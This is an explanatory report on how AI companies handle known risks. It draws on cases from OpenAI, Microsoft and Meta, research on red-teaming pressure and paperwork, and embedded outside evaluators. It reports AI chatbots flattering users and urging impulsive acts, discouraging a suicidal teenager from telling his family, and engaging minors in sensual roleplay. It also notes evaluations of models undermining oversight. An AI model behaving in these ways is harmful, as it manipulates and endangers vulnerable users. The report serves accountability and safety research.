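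Disclosure studies are therefore good evidence about what customers and researchers can check. A company trying to choose the safer of two agents will usually have no test results to compare, even if the developers have them. But the studies are weak evidence about how many risks developers leave unmitigated, because a careful developer can publish as little as a careless one.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt "off"

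What staff knew before a release helps explain why a company decides to leave a particular risk in place. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of one such decision a week after it went wrong.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

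OpenAI knew about the risk in advance. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o "for a while", and it was researching emotional reliance. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former leader of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities also argues that the company hadn't run the right tests.

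The tests that OpenAI did run looked good. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who liked it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against an impression that nobody had measured, and it released the update.

The trial with users was a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. If users like flattery, training on their ratings would make the model more flattering, and their ratings in the trial would make that change look like an improvement.

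OpenAI's account doesn't name who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Four employees told them that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going.

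OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, the company had listed the risk but failed to measure it. If the employees are right, its own staff had also identified the problem before the release, and the company went ahead without fixing it.

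Users quickly noticed the sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good.

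The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

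They also describe a safeguard that failed in use. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that checks one reply at a time could have passed the hotline message without detecting the harmful replies elsewhere in the conversation.

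OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, that August. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, compared it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

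### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

People whose job was to test the model gave the warning at OpenAI, and an engineer who tested an image generator on his own initiative gave one at Microsoft.

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead, started looking into Copilot Designer in December 2023 after discovering that he could get round some of its protections (Capital Brief, *Microsoft engineer warns its AI image tool creates violent, sexual images*). The product used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. O'Brien's (2024) account of what happened next, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, draws largely on Jones's letters and an interview with him.

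Microsoft first advised Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Jones says he reluctantly deleted the letter after a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers had demanded its removal. In February 2024 he met US Senate staff. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

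Jones was most concerned about harmful pictures that nobody had asked for. He wrote that the prompt "car accident" tended to produce some images that included a sexually objectified woman. He also reported violence, underage drinking and drug use, and political bias. According to CNN's *Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images*, he criticised Microsoft for marketing the product as safe for children despite what he said were known risks.

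A Microsoft engineer repeatedly asked the company to withdraw Designer until it had better safeguards. According to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he wrote that the company "refused that recommendation", so he asked it to add warnings for consumers instead.

Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, appreciated his work, and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels to investigate and fix the problems. In the reply as O'Brien reports it, Microsoft doesn't dispute the images, say how often they appeared, or identify who decided to keep Designer available.

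According to Jones, someone reported this risk and the company didn't fix it. Designer had filters at the time, so this is also a case of safeguards that didn't work well enough. The evidence comes mainly from one employee, whose examples can show that the product was able to produce such images, but not how often it did.

Jones said the core problem was in OpenAI's model, but that people who made images through ChatGPT didn't get the same harmful results because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft didn't need to wait for a better model to reduce the problem, since OpenAI had already done so in a product built on the same one. The advice to report the matter to OpenAI would also be incomplete, because the team that ran Designer controlled its filters.

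It is unclear whether his complaint changed the product. Microsoft reported improvements to Designer in May 2024, after NewsGuard tested it with political images, but that test can't show whether a request for a picture of a car accident still produced a sexualised image.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Jones complained about outputs that no one at Microsoft claimed to want, whereas Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to do something the company later said they should never have done.

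An internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's AI products. The news agency Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it on 14 August 2025. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, the rules had permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

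Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent it questions early that month. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta prohibits sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced this rule inconsistently. Stone also said Meta hadn't revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the updated document.

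This case fits the four failures awkwardly, because the people who wrote the rules had clearly considered romantic conversations with children and wrongly allowed them. A mistake like this also makes test results unreliable. If the rules allow a chatbot to flirt with a child, a test based on them will count every such reply as a pass and could show a defect rate of zero.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over child safety, and internal messages from the case became public in January 2026. TMJ News reports from the filings that Meta's safety and child-protection staff repeatedly raised concerns in early 2024 about companion chatbots and romantic or sexual scenarios involving under-18s. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the filings state that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved access for minors to chatbots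 that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

Some of the messages show Zuckerberg in favour of blocking explicit content for younger teenagers and stopping adults from having romantic conversations with under-18 characters, while others describe him as wanting fewer restrictions overall. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

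Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents", which is a fair caution about any messages selected by one side in a lawsuit. Even so, the messages are evidence that staff reported the risk well before August 2025 and that the company rejected at least one of the mitigations they proposed. Meta also failed to enforce its existing prohibition consistently, as Stone said.

A New Mexico jury found against Meta in spring 2026, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). The case concerned children's safety on Meta's services more broadly, so the verdict doesn't settle who was responsible for the chatbot rules.

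Some figures from the same trial are easy to misread. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor and expert witness, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. PWS's *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot* dates the test report to 6 June 2025 and gives failure rates of 66.8% for scenarios involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm.

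Meta says those rates come from tests of a product whose release it halted because of the results. If so, the process worked in this instance, because a red team found a severe risk and the company kept the product away from users instead of ignoring the risk. The rates also come from red teaming, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary conversations.

### Why nobody can calculate an overall rate

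Meta's halted chatbot became public knowledge because of a lawsuit, but most successful mitigations never come up in one. When a team fixes a fault before launch, users never see it, journalists have nothing to report, and the company has little reason to announce that its product was once dangerous. Failures are more likely to become public, though many stay hidden too.

The three cases came to light because users complained loudly, an employee wrote to a regulator, and a news agency obtained an internal document. They show that each company left a known risk in place at least once, but not how often this happens, even within those companies. The rate could be one known risk in five or one in 500.

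Calculating a rate would require a list of the risks companies knew about and a record of what happened to each. Companies don't publish these together. Microsoft, for example, doesn't publish its risk catalogue or the number of risks that its reviewers found and its teams then reduced.

Incident databases don't show how often known risks are left unmitigated. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the company involved had listed the risk, tested for it or tried to fix it. Li and colleagues counted few safety-feature failures, probably an undercount for the same reason.

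Even with complete records, the share of known risks left unmitigated would depend on how companies divided up their risks. If the benefits team mitigated four of the five risks it listed, it left 20% unmitigated. If it had listed the wrong-deadline risk separately for six types of benefit and mitigated all six, it would have had ten risks and left 10% unmitigated, with no change to the product. If the unmitigated risk was the missed suicidal crisis, either percentage would make the assistant look much safer than it was.

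## Why do assessments fail to change products, and what helps?

A company may leave a known risk in place because its engineers don't take the risk seriously, or because fixing it would delay a launch. The people who found the risk may have no authority over the product. A model supplier may have withheld information the team needed, or the rules may require only a completed form. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, training engineers to care about harm won't help a tester whose manager ignores the results.

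### Decoupling

Organisation theorists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation says it does, what it does, and what it achieves. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Organization Matters*. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose.

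Suppose the company with the benefits assistant requires every team to test its product in each language it supports. If the assistant's team ticks "tested in Spanish" without running a test, the policy is decoupled from practice. If the team runs the test, finds that the answers are vague and files the results where no one with authority will read them, the practice is decoupled from its purpose. An auditor who checks only whether test results exist would catch the first problem but not the second.

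Means-ends decoupling is more likely when people can't easily see whether a practice works. Organisations in this position tend to build more complicated internal structures and keep reforming them, which takes resources away from the original goal. Risk assessment is especially vulnerable because no one sees the harm it prevents, so a new form or committee can look like progress whether or not users are safer.

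### Staff who think it doesn't apply to them

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed policy-practice decoupling at a technology organisation. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, and interviewed some of the staff. They saw a governance team write templates, run training and coach data scientists individually, with very little effect.

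One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own work. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. When the researchers asked a data scientist about concerns, the data scientist replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

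Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff had learned from news stories to think of AI harm as race and gender bias, so people whose projects didn't involve race or gender saw nothing to assess. But the teams also treated responsible AI as minor compared with client deadlines. A data scientist who seems indifferent may just be doing what her employer rewards. The researchers observed only one organisation, mostly in meetings, and weren't allowed to record, so they can't tell these explanations apart from their notes.

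### An experiment with stories

The same researchers then ran an experiment to see whether stories could make people take the task more seriously. To attract people with little interest in ethics, they advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine learning. They analysed results from 29 practitioners, who each assessed a project of their own using two questions from Microsoft's impact assessment form, one about access to resources and opportunities and the other about stereotyping and demeaning output.

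Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, some people saw two ordinary AI-written stories about harm from their own system, and others saw two "sticky" stories, which the software had made more concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a company's maintenance software postpones repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. For the benefits assistant, a sticky story might describe how Dana Ruiz loses a promotion because of a sentence the assistant made up.

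| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw sticky stories spent three times as long on the second task as on the first, and twice as long as the other group. They also each found about one more new category of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said the field's societal harms were very low and listed none. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that a model could work worse on code from non-English projects.

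The experiment also gives some evidence that lack of time isn't the only reason people leave forms empty. None of the participants had a product to launch that day, yet six left the first task blank. Five of those six then saw sticky stories, and all five listed harms in the second task. The sixth saw ordinary stories and left the second task blank too.

Still, time spent and categories found are only rough signs of a good assessment. Participants spent some of the extra time reading and rereading the stories, and one person asked for three more and took 31 minutes on the task. The software also selected the most severe stories it had generated, which could draw attention to dramatic accidents and away from ordinary failures such as a wrong enrolment deadline. Nahar and colleagues showed each person the stories in a single session, so the effect might fade over repeated assessments.

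The experiment did not test whether any product changed. Two months later, the researchers sent a follow-up survey to 25 participants and received nine replies. All six respondents from the sticky-story group described changes, such as stricter checks on training data or new terms and conditions. The three from the other group described few or none. These are self-reports, and people who had made changes may have been more willing to answer. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion from the replies.

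### Launch dates and testers without power

Motivation can't explain why a product didn't change when testers cared about a problem and told their managers. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release.

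If a tester shows at that stage that the product's basic design is unsafe, the company may have to rebuild it and miss its launch date. One tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the testers should "let the blue team win" (the blue team defends the system).

Another tester worked on weather prediction software. The red team first made the system produce fake disaster reports, which managers thought might help promote the product on social media. The testers then found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders couldn't fix this flaw, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. The red team had demonstrated a severe risk but didn't have the authority to make anyone fix it.

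Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern is unlikely to be able to delay a launch that a senior engineer wants.

Ren and colleagues interviewed a small group in one country, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The managers, who might have described the same events differently, weren't interviewed. But earlier research cited in the study also found that launch pressure gets in the way of ethics work, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. Launch pressure and weak authority probably best explain why companies don't fix risks they know about, whereas weak motivation better explains why teams fail to list risks in the first place.

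### Rules that reward paperwork

Rules can also direct effort to the wrong place. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous medical advice that contained none of those terms. This is means-ends decoupling, because the tester did everything the rule required without establishing that the chatbot was safe.

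An engineer at an online shopping company said that violations were common in the industry, so the company only had to be less conspicuous to regulators than the worst offender, rather than safe. It would "aim to be the second least" compliant. A company that thinks this way will do whatever an inspector is likely to check and little else.

Teams can end up doing paperwork instead of safety work even when they act in good faith. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, found that employers rarely count good documentation towards promotion, and that the people who write it often aren't those who benefit from it. Under time pressure, writers leave difficult questions blank or copy text from documents about other systems, which is a sensible way to comply if a rule requires only that the document exists.

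### What model suppliers don't tell their customers

Many product teams use another company's model and need information about it. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how companies carry out impact assessments. It draws on research by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, meetings and interviews. Many of these companies had trouble getting the information they needed from model developers and other suppliers.

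Some suppliers withhold answers to protect trade secrets. Others may not know the answer, because the training data is too large for anyone to examine fully or because their own suppliers didn't tell them. Sometimes the customer is asking the wrong person. If the benefits team asks a salesperson how the developer tested the model in Spanish, the salesperson may not know.

Several companies told the Future of Privacy Forum that suppliers had become more open. One got answers by citing its legal obligations and the harm secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation. Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding a technical contact at the supplier, and considering a different supplier if the answers are inadequate. Companies may scrutinise well-known suppliers less. This saves time but could be a mistake, because a well-known model may still work badly in Spanish, for example.

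Poor information makes risks harder to predict, but it is a weak reason not to address a known risk. The benefits team can ask the assistant 200 questions in Spanish and improve the bad answers without knowing what was in the training data. If the fault is in the model, the team may need the supplier's help, but it can still add a filter, limit what the assistant does or delay the release.

### The case for writing things down

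People often neglect or copy documents, so a company might wonder whether to require them. Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. They identify four ways documentation could help: informing later users what a system is safe for, helping different departments discuss risks, prompting people to think about ethics, and improving development generally.

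If the engineer who added the filter against remarks about employees leaves the company, her replacement may notice that it slows the assistant down and want to remove it. A note explaining the invented remarks about Dana Ruiz could stop him. Without the note, he might not learn why the filter was there until someone complained.

The evidence is much weaker than the argument. Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that little direct evidence links documentation to better governance. They classify only seven of the studies they reviewed as research on practitioners in their real workplaces. Most of the others took place in a research setting or examined published documents. The review selected publications for their relevance instead of searching systematically. Most of the work concerns documents about data and models, so it applies only indirectly to a product's impact assessment.

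In one of the reviewed studies, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. But both groups struggled to come up with a concrete plan for addressing them.

Documents can be too long as well as too short. A reader with too much information may focus on a few details and miss the important ones, while a very short document may leave out the risk altogether. In another study, many non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. A reviewer of the benefits assistant would probably learn more from one page of test failures than from 40 pages about the model's design.

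### Making a finding lead to a decision

None of these researchers compared products built with and without a given remedy, so the case for each remedy rests mainly on whether it addresses a cause they observed.

A release gate is a rule that a product can't launch until it meets a condition. It helps against launch pressure because the launch stops automatically, without a junior tester having to persuade anyone. One developer told Nahar and colleagues that she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory, so a gate would at least get her to open one. But the researchers say it is still unclear whether mandatory steps lead people to think carefully or to do the minimum. In their experiment, some participants from companies with compulsory reviews found the process bureaucratic, and one who saw ordinary stories asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?"

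Teams can therefore pass a gate that requires a completed form just by filling it in. It is better to require a result, for example that the upper end of the range for invented remarks is below 2%. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested a virtual try-on app whose early results fell short of Apple's App Store release standards. This put the team under a lot of pressure, but the company's own managers couldn't waive the standards. Managers may put pressure on the testers instead, as the boss who wanted the blue team to win did.

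A company that allows exceptions should require a written reason for each one. Winecoff and Bogen report the theory that people choose more carefully when they have to justify their choices. If OpenAI's managers had needed to explain in writing why they were overruling the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off, they might have noticed that they had no test for flattery. But staff may avoid describing a harm candidly in case the document appears in a lawsuit or a newspaper. A company can make evasion harder by requiring specific facts: how often the harm is expected to occur, who would be hurt, who accepted the risk, and what finding would reverse the decision.

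Risks that don't block a release still need an owner and a due date. Berrick reports a trend towards making particular teams responsible for AI risk, though companies disagree about whether one team should own all of it. The owner must be able to act. Winecoff and Bogen point out that compliance staff can't change a product's code and data scientists can't carry out legal reviews. In the benefits example, the benefits manager owns the risk that the assistant gives a wrong deadline. He can correct the handbook, but if the assistant is reading last year's edition, he needs an engineer. The company should reserve some of an engineer's time for him and decide what happens if the problem isn't fixed by the due date, such as switching off answers about deadlines. There is no direct evidence that these steps reduce harm, but they take little effort and make inaction easier to spot.

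Rerunning tests after each change has the clearest support, because it shows whether a fix worked and whether a later update undid it. Many of the companies Berrick describes already repeat their assessments when a system changes significantly or they use it in a new setting. But reruns can't reveal a harm that has no test, and practitioners often give low priority to measuring harms they don't know how to fix.

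Building assessment into engineers' existing work also helps. Winecoff and Bogen cite research in which people made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations when they had to write documentation in a separate tool. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development because changes are easier to make early on.

### Protecting people who object

Gates and deadlines depend on someone reporting bad results honestly. Business units may resist when risk managers recommend restrictions, and the decision then tends to move to senior leaders, according to *AI governance behind the scenes*, Altiorem's summary of Berrick's study. Testers need a way to reach those leaders without going through the manager who wants to launch.

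A company could protect testers by banning launch managers from setting their pay or ending their contracts, letting testers send their reports to reviewers unedited, and recording any objection next to the release decision. These measures might also have helped Shane Jones, who says he deleted an open letter to OpenAI about its image model after a manager told him Microsoft's lawyers had demanded that he remove it.

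There is fairly good evidence that testers face pressure, but the studies don't show that formal protection removes it. Ren and colleagues' interviewees described managers who mostly gave hints, which are hard to ban and even harder to prove. The tester whose boss wanted the blue team to win and the tester on the weather project were both outsourced workers, so hiring outsiders doesn't solve the problem if the company that hires them can also tell them to stop.

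### Too much process

A reasonable objection is that more process makes teams slower without making them more careful. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed already had templates, training and coaching, but its data scientists did the minimum. Some companies in Berrick's study struggled to manage several internal risk processes at once, and some found it hard to assess every use of AI because their products changed so often. Engineers who have to fill in the same long form for a spelling checker and a medical chatbot will learn to rush through it without much thought.

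The usual reply is to scale the requirements to the risk. Suppose reviewers have 2,000 hours a year for 200 products, or 10 hours each if they divide the time equally. They could instead spend 60 hours on each of the 20 riskiest products and still have more than four hours for each of the other 180. The total review time would be the same, but far more of it would go to products that could seriously hurt someone.

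This works only if the company can tell which products are risky. The data scientist who saw no responsible AI concerns would presumably have put that project in the lowest category. Teams would find it harder to dismiss a factual question, such as whether the product stores health information, than one about whether it raises concerns. Reviewers can also give a few randomly chosen "low-risk" products the full 60 hours to see what the sorting missed. Meta's automated reviews need the same check because they also depend on what the product team writes in a questionnaire.

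Some companies save time by using one assessment for several similar products, but Berrick found that it's unclear how similar the products have to be. The benefits company might reuse its assessment for an assistant that answers pensioners' questions. The software could be identical, but a retired person may have no colleague or manager who would notice a wrong answer.

### Outside assessors who can publish

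An outside assessor with the right to publish is harder to silence than an employee or a contractor. In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began letting such assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had promised in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It says it can't make all of its safety information public, so it wants outsiders to examine that information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

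EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement with weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during its review. Even so, readers have more reason to trust a favourable review if the company couldn't have suppressed an unfavourable one.

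METR's first reports with greater access came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published this disagreement, which an employee might have raised only in an internal meeting.

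According to the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning, but they know that they are relying on METR's judgement.

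OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. It sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review could be very useful, because a flawed test can mislead everyone who relies on it.

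Sam Altman promised assessors the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that no one forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

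Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff are spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo insisted on the right to disclose the conditions it worked under. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Without the right to disclose this, the public might have taken an inconclusive report as a sign that there was nothing to find.

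It's too early to know whether these arrangements make AI safer. A published disagreement pressures a company, but the company still decides what to release. The assessors also concentrate on dangers from frontier models, so they would probably miss an assistant that gives employees the wrong insurance deadline. A company with an ordinary product could adopt the most useful contract term at little cost, by hiring an outside tester who is allowed to tell customers what they tested, what they found and what the company wouldn't let them see.
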